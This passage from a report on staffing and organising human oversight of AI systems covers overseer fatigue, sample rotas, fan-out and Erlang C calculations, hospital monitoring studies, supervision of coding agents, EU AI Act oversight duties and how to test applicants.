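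Fatigue is difficult to measure at work. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) note in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* that controllers cannot take the psychomotor vigilance task while handling traffic. They combined heart rate, breathing and three other signals from wearable devices into a single index. Among 13 trainees in a simulator, the index changed significantly between the start and end of sessions (p = 0.004), but scores on the vigilance task did not (p = 0.379). Among 38 working controllers measured before and after a shift, the change in the index was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The index shows a change in the body's state, but the results do not establish that people with worse readings miss more. It is too early to use such a device to decide who may stay at the display.

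For now, organisations depend on people noticing fatigue in themselves and their colleagues. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains that when a nuclear plant wants to waive a work-hour limit, a supervisor must assess the worker within the four hours before they exceed it. If the worker is likely to become fatigued during the extra hours, the plant must refuse the waiver or set conditions on the work. Plants must also immediately stop anyone who appears impaired, for whatever reason, from performing the duties the rules cover.

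Fatigue is harder to assess in overseers who work from home. In June 2026, the NRC proposed letting more plants assess fatigue by video, but only if a trained person is in the room with the worker. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains that some signs of impairment are not noticeable on a screen. When overseers work alone at home, no trained person is in the room, so the company depends even more on their willingness to admit that they are tired.

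Overseers will report fatigue only if they lose little by it. Someone who would lose a day's pay or a good performance rating has a strong reason to stay at the display and hope that nothing happens. The organisation should therefore pay them for the shift, keep the report out of their appraisal and have someone ready to take over. Without a replacement, a supervisor may have to choose between a tired overseer and none. If one person reports fatigue repeatedly, someone may need to talk to them privately about sleep or health. Reports from several people on the same shift point to a bad rota.

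Nuclear plants must also review their work hours every year. They look at everyone who averaged more than 54 hours a week, received more than one waiver or had a fatigue assessment, and judge whether they employ enough staff. The NRC has proposed that plants stop sending it annual fatigue reports, though they would still keep the records. It cites the decline in waivers since 2009 as evidence that the controls work. But fewer waivers show only that plants exceed the limits less often, and operators who work within the limits may still be tired.

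Some programmes also allow naps. In July 2024, the FAA and NATCA agreed to develop a policy that would set minimum lengths for rest breaks and let controllers nap during them when staffing and workload allow. FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in force since August, forbids sleep in the areas where controllers handle aircraft, whereas the earlier wording forbade it whenever they had assigned duties. The notice sets no minimum break length. The agreement calls for recovery time after a nap, because people are often groggy when they wake and should not go straight back to a live display.

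### Two sample rotas

The example rotas below are based on the evidence but untested. The first covers one live-monitoring seat for eight hours. Two overseers, A and B, alternate every 30 minutes, and a third qualified person relieves them for an hour in total so both can eat.

| Time | At the display | Away from the display |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | A and B alternate every 30 minutes, starting with A | The other person rests or does light work; A's meal break starts at 11:30 |
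| 12:00–12:30 | Relief | A on meal break, B resting |
| 12:30–13:00 | B | A on meal break |
| 13:00–13:30 | A | B on meal break |
| 13:30–14:00 | Relief | B on meal break, A resting |
| 14:00–16:00 | A and B alternate every 30 minutes, starting with A | The other person rests or does light work; B's meal break ends at 14:30 |

Each overseer spends three and a half hours at the display, in half-hour turns with rests of equal length, and has a 90-minute meal break. The turns and rests follow Mackworth's experiment. Light work away from the display might include writing up an incident, but not watching another system.

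The drawback is that this arrangement requires 15 handovers during the shift. If the incoming overseer arrives five minutes early each time, the handovers take 75 minutes of staff time and shorten most of the half-hour rests to 25 minutes. Hour-long turns would cut handovers by about half. An organisation could try them if its own measurements show that overseers catch as many problems in the second half-hour as in the first. It should measure this separately for day and night shifts.

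At night, a half-hour break is too short to take a nap and recover properly afterwards. The 90-minute meal break could be used for this, ideally before the worst hours. If two people worked without a relief, one would have to watch the display for 90 minutes without a pause while the other took this break.

The second rota is for one person who reviews a queue of AI outputs and largely controls the pace.

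| Time | Work | Rule for breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:15 | Read about changes to the system and recently found errors | – |
| 09:15–12:00 | Review, with the most serious cases first | Stop at any time; take at least 10 minutes after no more than an hour |
| 12:00–13:00 | Meal break | The reviewer may move it earlier or later |
| 13:00–15:30 | Review | As in the morning |
| 15:30–16:30 | Feedback on missed errors, discussion of disputed cases, other duties | As needed |
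| 16:30–17:00 | Finish or write up open cases | – |

With the minimum breaks, this leaves a little over four and a half hours for review. The one-hour maximum is based on the baggage-screening simulation, and many reviewers will choose to stop sooner. When outputs are short and arrive quickly, the maximum should be closer to 20 or 30 minutes.

Reviewers are not free to choose their own breaks if stopping to rest puts them behind on an hourly quota. A manager who needs a target should therefore set it for the whole day and count breaks as working time. The review software could also stop offering new cases after an hour, since people absorbed in a queue may not notice how long they have been working.

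Neither rota suits on-request assistance. An overseer who must answer within seconds is not resting while they wait, even if no request comes for an hour. The nuclear rule similarly counts breaks as working time unless the person has a real chance to sleep. These overseers therefore need scheduled breaks when someone else takes the requests.

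## How many AI systems can one person oversee, and how many staff does that take?

The number of systems to give each overseer and the number of people to hire both depend on how often a system needs a person, how long each intervention takes and how long the system can safely wait. Most of the research concerns robots, drones and hospital patients, and only a few recent figures come from people who run several software agents at once.

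### Fan-out

In 2003 the robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many similar robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula in a form equivalent to this one:

fan-out = (time a system can run alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

A system can run alone until its performance drops below an acceptable level. The overseer then has to intervene, which includes finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and fixing it. Suppose a warehouse robot works for 10 minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes 2 minutes. While that robot works alone, the overseer can help five others, so the fan-out (the number of robots one person can oversee) is 10/2 + 1 = 6.

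One person can oversee at most six of these robots, and only by working every second while the robots need help in strict rotation, so that none ever waits. The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently.

In most early experiments, one person could control about a dozen robots or vehicles at most. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that adding simulated robots to a search task brought diminishing returns after about eight. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

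Researchers still use fan-out to plan studies. In pilot trials for *FleetScape* (2026), which tested a display for supervising drone fleets, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interventions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The rest involved taking manual control, which took 38 seconds on average, or replanning a route, which took 51. Depending on the mix of these two longer tasks, the average intervention lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 9 to 12 drones.

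Fan-out estimates are much higher for robots that seldom need help. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a person occasionally took over from a robot that was learning to handle objects. The person intervened for 21 of 2,472 seconds on the task that needed the least help, and for 42 of 1,365 seconds on the task that needed the most. At those rates, ten robots would keep one person busy for 8.5% to 31% of the time, and the fan-out would be roughly 32 to 118 robots. But the researchers measured one robot at a time, and they point out that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long each would wait.

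*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a small experiment in which one person guided either one robot or several at once as they planned how to move objects in clutter. Each task had a five-minute limit, so 20 tasks could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one, but at most 25 minutes in groups of four. In groups, planning took slightly longer and fewer attempts succeeded. The system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

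### Waiting and switching

Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula to include waiting:

fan-out = time a system can run alone / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

A system may wait because the overseer is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Overseers also lose time when they switch between systems, because they have to work out where the new one is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell treat this reorientation as part of the intervention. They could not measure it separately, because they could tell from mouse clicks which drone a person had selected but not when that person had understood its situation.

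The effect on the warehouse example is large. The delays in this table are illustrative.

| Time alone | Intervention | Reorientation | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 min | 2 min | – | – | 6.0 |
| 10 min | 2 min | 30 s | – | 5.0 |
| 10 min | 2 min | 30 s | 1 min | 3.9 |
| 10 min | 2 min | 30 s | 3 min | 2.8 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting occurs in practice by having 12 people supervise four simulated military drones, which flew planned routes to targets. The participants, most of them with pilot training, changed the routes when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the task, armed and fired the weapons. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The job combined on-request assistance with live monitoring, because a message accompanied some problems but participants had to look for the others.

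Problems that the participant had not yet noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for the participant to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone and 82 seconds while the participant worked on a solution. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

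The 36% reduction occurred with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence. The waits also came from people who had four drones each. Someone with eight would probably notice problems later, so a fan-out calculated from those waits would be too high.

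An organisation could reduce the largest of these delays by having systems detect their own problems and raise an alarm. Staff could then step in when alerted instead of monitoring live, but only for problems the system can detect. Someone would still have to watch for the others, such as a drone flying in the wrong direction without registering an error.

### How many patients can one person watch?

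In hospitals, technicians in a central room use automatic alarms to help them watch the live heart rhythms of dozens of cardiac patients, and they phone a nurse when something looks wrong. This work closely resembles watching many AI systems on a dashboard.

In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Segall, Hobbs and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 42 technicians and nurses. Each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours in a simulation built largely from real recordings, while also documenting events and making calls. During the session, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment.

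Response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased. People with 48 patients failed to report the emergency within 20 seconds significantly more often than people with any smaller number. Performance on the other tasks also declined as the load grew. But with only about eight people at each load, the trial could easily have missed a difference between 32 and 40 patients. The trial is good evidence that people perform worse with 48 patients than with fewer, but it does not establish a safe number.

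The type of alert may matter as much as the number of patients. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 12 technicians watched 36 patients for an hour.

| Alert | How it appeared | Time to recognise it |
|---|---|---:|
| Urgent | Sound and screen | 9 seconds |
| Warning | Sound and screen | 35 seconds |
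| Medium | Sound and screen | 39 seconds |
| Advisory | Screen only | 13 minutes |

The technicians responded correctly 52% of the time, and their sensitivity (d′) was 0.48, only slightly better than guessing. Their performance did not change significantly during the hour, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The silent alerts were also the least urgent, and technicians may have sensibly left them until later. Even so, 13 minutes is a long time for a problem to stay on a screen, and an organisation that relies on silent warnings should not assume that someone at a busy display will see them soon.

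Some hospitals already work at the highest load in the trial. DeWaay and Steinberg summarise a 2016 study by Cantillon and colleagues of a Cleveland Clinic centre where one technician watched 48 patients, with lead technicians to help during emergencies. Over 13 months, 979 monitored patients had a change in heart rhythm or rate in the hour before staff called an emergency team. The centre accurately detected the change in 79% of these patients, and the technicians missed it in most of the others.

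The hospitals recorded 122 cardiac arrests during those 13 months and 126 in the 13 months before. This is reassuring, but the hospitals had also begun to follow stricter guidelines on which patients to monitor, and the study had no randomised comparison group. Nurses near the patients also shared responsibility for watching them. The result therefore does not show that one person could safely watch 48 AI systems if nobody else was close to those systems.

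### Too busy or too quiet

Utilisation is the share of working time an overseer spends on cases. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70%. In the warehouse example, each robot takes 2 of every 12 minutes, or about 17% of the overseer's time. Four robots bring utilisation to 67% and five bring it to 83%. A 70% limit therefore allows four robots, compared with six under the fan-out formula.

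Very low utilisation can also make operators lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency, though Cummings and Mitchell give no figure for when this starts. On the easiest task in *Reverse to Advance*, someone with ten robots would be idle for more than 90% of the time. That person could be given more robots, or a second duty that they can drop at once, such as reviewing finished work. A second duty suits on-request assistance, where an alarm calls the overseer back, but is riskier in live monitoring, where competing tasks encourage complacency.

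Utilisation is also a poor measure of effort in live monitoring. A technician may handle only a few alarms in an hour but has to keep watching in between. In Sanghavi's simulation, technicians rated their workload at 38 out of 100 before the session and 64 after it. A manager who counted only the minutes spent on alarms could conclude that a technician could take on more patients.

### Staffing a team that answers requests

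When several overseers share incoming requests, an organisation can estimate how long requests will wait with Erlang C, a formula that call centres use to set staffing levels.

Suppose a fleet sends 120 requests an hour and each takes 90 seconds to handle. That makes 120 × 90 = 10,800 seconds of work per hour, enough to occupy exactly three people. Call this load a, so a = 3, and call the number of staff c. The probability that a request has to wait is:

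P(wait) = B / (S + B)

where B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait, counting requests that someone answers at once as zero, is:

mean wait = P(wait) × handling time / (c − a)

With five staff, B = (243 / 120) × 5/2 ≈ 5.06 and S = 1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 3.375 ≈ 16.38. The probability of waiting is 5.06 / 21.44, or about 24%, and the mean wait is 0.236 × 90 / 2 ≈ 11 seconds.

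| Staff | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 100% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | All, eventually |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 46 s | 26% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 11 s | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 3 s | 1% |

In theory, three people have enough time for the work, but they cannot recover the time they lose when no requests come in. The fan-out formula also ignores this idle time. If each system sends one request an hour, this fleet has 120 systems. The formula allows 40 systems per person, which gives three overseers. With five overseers, each would have 24 systems.

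The right number of staff depends on what happens while a system waits. If a robot can stand still without causing problems, four people may be enough, even though they are busy more than 70% of the time. If a stopped vehicle blocks a road, an organisation may care less about the mean wait than about the 6% of requests (about seven an hour) that wait over a minute with five staff.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones; if every case took exactly 90 seconds, waits would be roughly half as long. In the model, any overseer can take any request, all work equally fast, and they handle requests in order of arrival. The model also assumes that no system withdraws its request or becomes more dangerous while it waits.

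Small errors in estimating handling time matter when staff are busy. If overseers need another 15 seconds to work out what a system was doing, each request takes 105 seconds. The mean wait then rises from 46 seconds to about 155 with four staff, but only from 11 to 26 with five. An organisation that times its overseers from opening a request to pressing a button may leave out the notes they write afterwards, and so hire too few people.

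Sharing requests across a team reduces waiting. If four overseers each had their own quarter of the fleet, each would receive 30 requests an hour and utilisation would still be 75%, but the mean wait would be 270 seconds instead of 46. One overseer could have three requests waiting while another had none. But an overseer who always handles the same systems gets to know them and may need less time for each request. A team could give everyone a home group of systems and let anyone who is free take a request that has waited more than a few seconds.

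### When many systems ask at once

Requests often have a common cause. A software update can introduce the same fault into every robot, and a power cut that puts out the traffic lights can stop every driverless vehicle in a district. Erlang C does not account for these bursts because it assumes that systems make requests independently of one another.

Suppose 20 systems need help at the same moment, all five overseers are free, and each case takes 90 seconds. The first five systems get help at once, the next five wait 90 seconds, and the last five wait four and a half minutes.

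| Staff | Mean wait at the normal rate | Mean wait in the burst | Longest wait in the burst |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 46 s | 180 s | 360 s |
| 5 | 11 s | 135 s | 270 s |
| 6 | 3 s | 108 s | 270 s |
| 10 | Under 0.1 s | 45 s | 90 s |

Adding a sixth person cuts the normal wait by almost three-quarters but doesn't shorten the wait for systems at the end of a burst. Delays also continue after the burst, because ordinary requests keep coming. Five people can handle 200 requests an hour and normally receive 120, so they can clear a backlog at 80 an hour. They catch up in about 15 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for four people.

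Hiring enough overseers for the worst burst of requests would leave most of the team idle on an ordinary day. Designing systems that can wait safely for several minutes is cheaper, as is ranking requests so that a vehicle on a railway crossing comes before one in a car park. If 20 systems have the same problem, the software could let an overseer apply one answer to all of them, though a wrong answer would affect all 20. An organisation can also keep people nearby on work they can interrupt, such as queue review, and call them in when the number of waiting requests passes a set limit.

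Slower changes in demand also lengthen waits. An average of 120 requests an hour might consist of 60 in quiet hours and 180 in busy ones. At 180 an hour, four people cannot keep up, and with five people the mean wait approaches 137 seconds if the busy period lasts long enough. Staffing should therefore be based on the busiest part of the day rather than the daily average.

### From seats to people

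Five overseers on duty at all times means five seats, and filling a seat around the clock takes far more than one employee. A week has 168 hours. Suppose an employee has a 40-hour contract, loses 15% of that time to holidays, sickness and training, and spends 85% of each remaining shift at the screen, with the rest going to breaks and handovers:

40 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 28.9 hours a week at the screen

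One seat then needs 168 / 28.9 ≈ 5.8 people, and five seats need about 29. For comparison, Cantillon and colleagues' cost estimate for the Cleveland Clinic centre allowed 5.2 full-time employees for each technician's seat, which covers 48 patients. That works out to about 32 hours at the screen per employee each week, slightly more than the 28.9 in the example.

The break pattern affects how many staff are needed more than anything else. The sample live-monitoring rota, with two overseers alternating and a relief, takes 17 hours of staff time to cover eight hours, so staff spend only 47% of their time at the display.

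| Arrangement | Hours per employee at the screen each week | People for one seat | People for five seats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% absence and training, 85% of shift at the screen | 28.9 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 25% absence and training, 85% of shift at the screen | 25.5 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 15% absence and training, two people alternating with a relief | 16.0 | 10.5 | 52 or 53 |

Live monitoring with frequent rests therefore needs almost twice as many people per seat as on-request assistance. An organisation that budgets for 5.8 people per seat cannot give its overseers half-hour turns without leaving the display unattended.

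A 24-hour operation may not need five seats all day. If requests fall by half, to 60 an hour, for eight hours each night, three people can answer them with a mean wait of 14 seconds. The team can't shrink by quite half, because random surges in requests cause longer waits when fewer people are on duty. Five seats for 16 hours and three for eight come to 728 hours a week instead of 840, which takes about 25 people instead of 29.

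Even a few vacancies can make waits much longer. If a tenth of the 29 posts are empty, the remaining staff can fill only about four and a half of the five seats. For half the week, four people then do the work of five, and the mean wait in those hours is 46 seconds instead of 11. Overtime can close the gap, but it makes overseers more tired. Hiring ahead of expected departures, early enough to allow for the months new overseers spend in training, is safer.

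Published ratios of systems to overseers, such as those for robotaxi fleets, need to specify whether they count overseers on duty or on the payroll. The fleet of 120 systems in these calculations has 24 systems for each overseer on duty but only about four for each overseer on the payroll.

Queue review is simpler to staff if outputs can wait until the next working day. Suppose an office produces 2,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes three minutes. That is 100 hours of review a day. A reviewer with sensible breaks and other duties can do about four and a half hours of it, so the office needs about 22 reviewers at work and 26 on the payroll to allow for absence and training. If it employs only 13, it must check only half of the outputs, hold back a growing backlog or cut each check to a minute and a half. Reviewers who face a fixed daily total may well shorten their checks without telling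 anyone.

### Supervising several software agents

Programmers increasingly run several AI agents at once, mostly reviewing the agents' work in a queue and occasionally responding to requests for help. Much of the published information comes from companies that sell these agents, and it describes how people use them more than how well people oversee them.

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with its programming agent. Some engineers said they "constantly have at least a few" copies of the agent running. One expected to answer for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes" in future. But more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and many described checking the results closely, especially when the stakes were high.

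Anthropic did not measure how much time its staff spent managing agents. The nearest figure is one engineer's estimate that at least 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code rather than writing it. Some staff also said tasks took longer with the agent, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. The answers were not anonymous, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to respond.

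The usage records are firmer evidence. Between February and August 2025, the agent's longest run of actions without human input in an average session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became somewhat harder. The agent therefore needed people less often, though the records don't show whether people checked its work as thoroughly. Anthropic's models have improved since then, so the runs are probably longer now.

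The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a later Anthropic analysis, in which the longest one in a thousand stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and early 2026. Most stretches were much shorter. Using 45 minutes in the fan-out formula as the time an agent can run alone would also be a mistake, because an agent can make a serious error in its second minute and still keep working for another 45.

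In a report on coding trends for 2026, Anthropic describes the engineer's main role as directing agents and evaluating their output, and expects skilled engineers to take several features through development at once. How many depends on how long they need to check each piece of work, and longer independent runs do not necessarily help:

| Situation | Agent works alone | Person checks the result | Fan-out |
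|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 20 min | 10 min | 3 |
| Agent takes on tasks twice as long, with twice as much to check | 40 min | 20 min | 3 |
| Agent does the original task twice as fast | 10 min | 10 min | 2 |
| Person only skims the original result | 20 min | 1 min | 21 |

When agents work faster, one person can check fewer of them but still receives more finished work per hour. Skimming the agents' work raises the calculated number of agents per person sevenfold, because the formula counts any intervention as adequate. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so a programmer who keeps 20 agents busy may be overseeing very few of them.

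The time people spend on each agent is hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which a staff member typed at least one message. A window counts only once even if the person typed into several sessions, so nobody is credited with three hours of work in one hour. But a window with a single short message counts as ten full minutes, while 20 minutes of reading, which matters most for oversight, may not count at all.

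A team that wants to set its own limit could record how long people take to check an agent's work properly, including the reading, and start with the largest number of agents that keeps utilisation below about 70%. In the example above, each agent takes up 10 minutes in every 30, so the starting limit is two. The team should let someone keep a third agent only if they still catch as many errors as they did with two.

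## Who should oversee AI systems, and what must they know?

A fully staffed rota achieves little if the overseers can't recognise a wrong output or have no power to act on one. European Union law addresses both problems in general terms for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

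### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the provider's duties, in the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
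- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These requirements apply to the product, so a provider could meet all of them and the deployer could still assign an untrained person to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, and must suspend the system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. Otherwise they may organise their resources as they see fit.

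A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the matches with the most serious consequences may need only one check.

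The two checks should be separate because the second checker may otherwise defer to the first. Suppose a system reports 900 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. One checker lets 180 through, and two who make independent mistakes let 36 through. If the second checker sees the first one's verdicts and goes along with 60% of the mistakes, 108 get through. Even checkers who never confer may make the same mistake, because a strong resemblance can fool them both. Each may also rely on the other to check carefully. Gaube and colleagues identified this diffusion of responsibility as a risk when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, and they concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

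None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them.

| Type of high-risk system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
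| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same regulation moves machinery to separate rules. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add safety requirements for AI in machinery that reflect the Act's design requirements, including those on oversight. The list of articles to carry over does not include Article 26. A company whose warehouse robots are high-risk only because they are machinery may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent person to operate the stop button that the law requires.

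A weaker duty already covers staff who work with any AI system. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that these staff had enough AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and under the amended article they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the next year or more, then, most European organisations can decide how much an overseer must know.

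Even after 2027, deployers will have to decide what counts as "necessary" competence, training and authority, because Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set no qualification, hours of training, minimum detection rate, maximum shift or limit on the number of systems per person. On automation bias, they require only that overseers can remain aware of it, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it.

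The Commission must publish guidelines on both articles, but its May 2026 draft covered only which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). A draft European standard on human oversight, open to public comment until October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It also covers every sector, so it is unlikely to specify whom a hospital or bank should appoint.

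### Three candidates for the job

An organisation can appoint an expert in the work the AI now does, a specialist in how AI systems fail, or a general operator trained in the controls and procedures. The comparison below is inferred from what each person knows, not from an experiment.

| Candidate | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a radiologist | An answer that makes no sense in the field | Faults that show up only across many cases | Queue review and difficult requests |
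| AI-failure specialist | Known failure patterns and gradual loss of accuracy | A fluent answer that is wrong on the substance | Checks on many outputs at once |
| General operator | Events that an alarm or a clear rule identifies | Errors that take subject knowledge to see | Live monitoring and routine requests |

Domain experts are most clearly needed where the overseer must judge an output on its merits. For example, someone without training in the relevant science could not have checked whether the AI agents' X-ray results made physical sense.

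Experience also seems to help people decide when to act. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles on automated systems that mention oversight. One of them, a 2018 study of remote ship monitoring by Man and colleagues, found that experienced operators performed better in high-stakes situations. They were better at ranking tasks, avoiding unnecessary interventions and managing emergencies when several alarms sounded together. But a control room on land lacks many of the cues that seafarers learn to use on board, so some of that experience does not transfer. The review also relies on a literature search from November 2022, before most organisations had AI systems like today's to oversee.

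Domain experts have drawbacks too. They cost more, they may find the job dull, and once the AI does the work, they may lose the skill that qualified them to oversee it. Their knowledge of how people go wrong in their field is also a poor guide to AI errors, such as an invented reference in text with no spelling mistakes.

A specialist in AI failures knows that AI systems can invent references and may do badly on cases unlike those in their training data. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers increasingly need this kind of technical knowledge, particularly when several AI systems interact. But the specialist usually cannot tell whether a particular diagnosis is right.

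The general operator is like the hospital technicians who watch heart monitors and leave treatment to the nurses. This arrangement works only if the operator can tell which cases to pass on, because an expert who sees only those cases can't catch the ones the operator misses. The technicians in Sanghavi's simulation often responded wrongly to alerts.

### What experiments show about expertise

Recent experiments show that neither kind of knowledge is enough alone, but they provide much less evidence of how much each one helps. The physicians in Biro's 2025 experiment missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages despite years of medical training. Because all the reviewers were physicians, the experiment can't show how much that training helped, and lay readers might have caught almost none of the errors.

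Knowing about AI does not make people immune to its errors either. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues asked physicians trained in the use of AI to diagnose clinical cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors made less accurate diagnoses than those whose advice was sound. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial did not test whether they would have done even worse without it.

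The 2026 programming experiment with silent defects suggests that overseers need a more specific kind of knowledge. The people who missed the defects could program, but they didn't know which check would expose the particular fault or what a bad result would look like. That knowledge involves both the domain and the AI system, and people probably acquire it by studying the system's actual mistakes in their own line of work.

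A fair test would give domain experts and other staff the same outputs, train half of each group on the system's known failures, and compare how often each of the four resulting groups catches errors and how often it flags correct outputs. Until an organisation has such results for its own system, a domain expert trained in that system's failures is the safer choice for queue review. It might take days to teach a nurse how a triage tool fails, far less than the years a software tester would need to learn nursing.

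Few organisations can afford an expert in every oversight role, and they do not always need one. Gaube and colleagues describe shared oversight in which an operator monitors individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. In the fleet that sends 120 requests an hour, general operators might handle nine in ten and pass the other 12 to an expert. If each of those takes five minutes, they fill the expert's hour, so even this modest escalation rate requires two experts on duty.

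### Skills for each form of work

All overseers need to know something about the domain, how the system typically fails and when to intervene. They must also be able to stay attentive and communicate. How much they need of each kind of knowledge and skill depends on the form of work.

| Skill | Live monitoring | On-request assistance | Queue review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Enough to recognise an abnormal state | Enough to choose a safe action | Enough to reach an independent verdict |
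| Typical failures | Those that set off no alarm | Requests that come late or misdescribe the problem | Plausible errors that the system repeats |
| When to intervene | Fast decisions, by rules learnt beforehand | Which request comes first, and when to stop the system | When to correct, reject or escalate |
| Sustained attention | Long periods with few events | Quick changes from waiting to acting | The same standard for the last case as for the first |
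| Communication | Calling for help, handing over | Short exchanges with people at the scene | Written reasons that a colleague can follow |

The time needed to switch tasks is easy to underestimate. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they could take control of an automated vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 375 metres in that time. Remote staff for driverless vehicles face a similar problem whenever a request interrupts them. Some countries regulate the training and licensing of these staff separately.

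### Testing applicants

The most direct test of domain knowledge is a sample of the job. Applicants review real outputs, some sound and some containing known errors, and the employer calculates how often they catch the errors and how often they wrongly flag sound outputs.

Such a test needs more cases than most interviews allow. With 20 wrong outputs, an applicant who would catch 80% in the long run will usually score from 13 to 19, and one who would catch 90% will usually score from 15 to 20, so the employer can't reliably tell them apart. With 100 wrong outputs, the first applicant will usually score from 72 to 88, but reviewing those and 100 sound outputs at three minutes each takes ten hours. A practical compromise is to screen out very weak applicants with a two-hour test of 20 wrong and 20 sound outputs, then use a trial period to gather the rest of the evidence.

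An employer cannot expect outside candidates to know how a particular system fails, but it can test how quickly they learn. It can explain ten past failures, then show candidates new outputs, some of which contain the same kinds of fault. Good overseers also know when to leave a system alone, so a simulation that tests the decision to intervene should include alarming situations that resolve themselves as well as ones that call for a stop.

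Communication is easy to test with a mock handover. An applicant briefs one assessor on a system whose alarm has been switched off, and a second assessor, who has heard only the briefing, tries to take over. If the second assessor doesn't realise the alarm is off, the briefing was poor, even if it sounded fluent.

Sustained attention is the hardest skill to test. A ten-minute exercise with constant key presses is unlike a quiet night shift, and applicants who want the job will try harder than they would six months into it. An hour of simulated monitoring with a few rare events is closer to the work, but even a good result shows only what someone can do when they know an employer is watching. Job design and breaks protect against lapses in attention better than selection does.

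#### The X-ray Object Recognition Test

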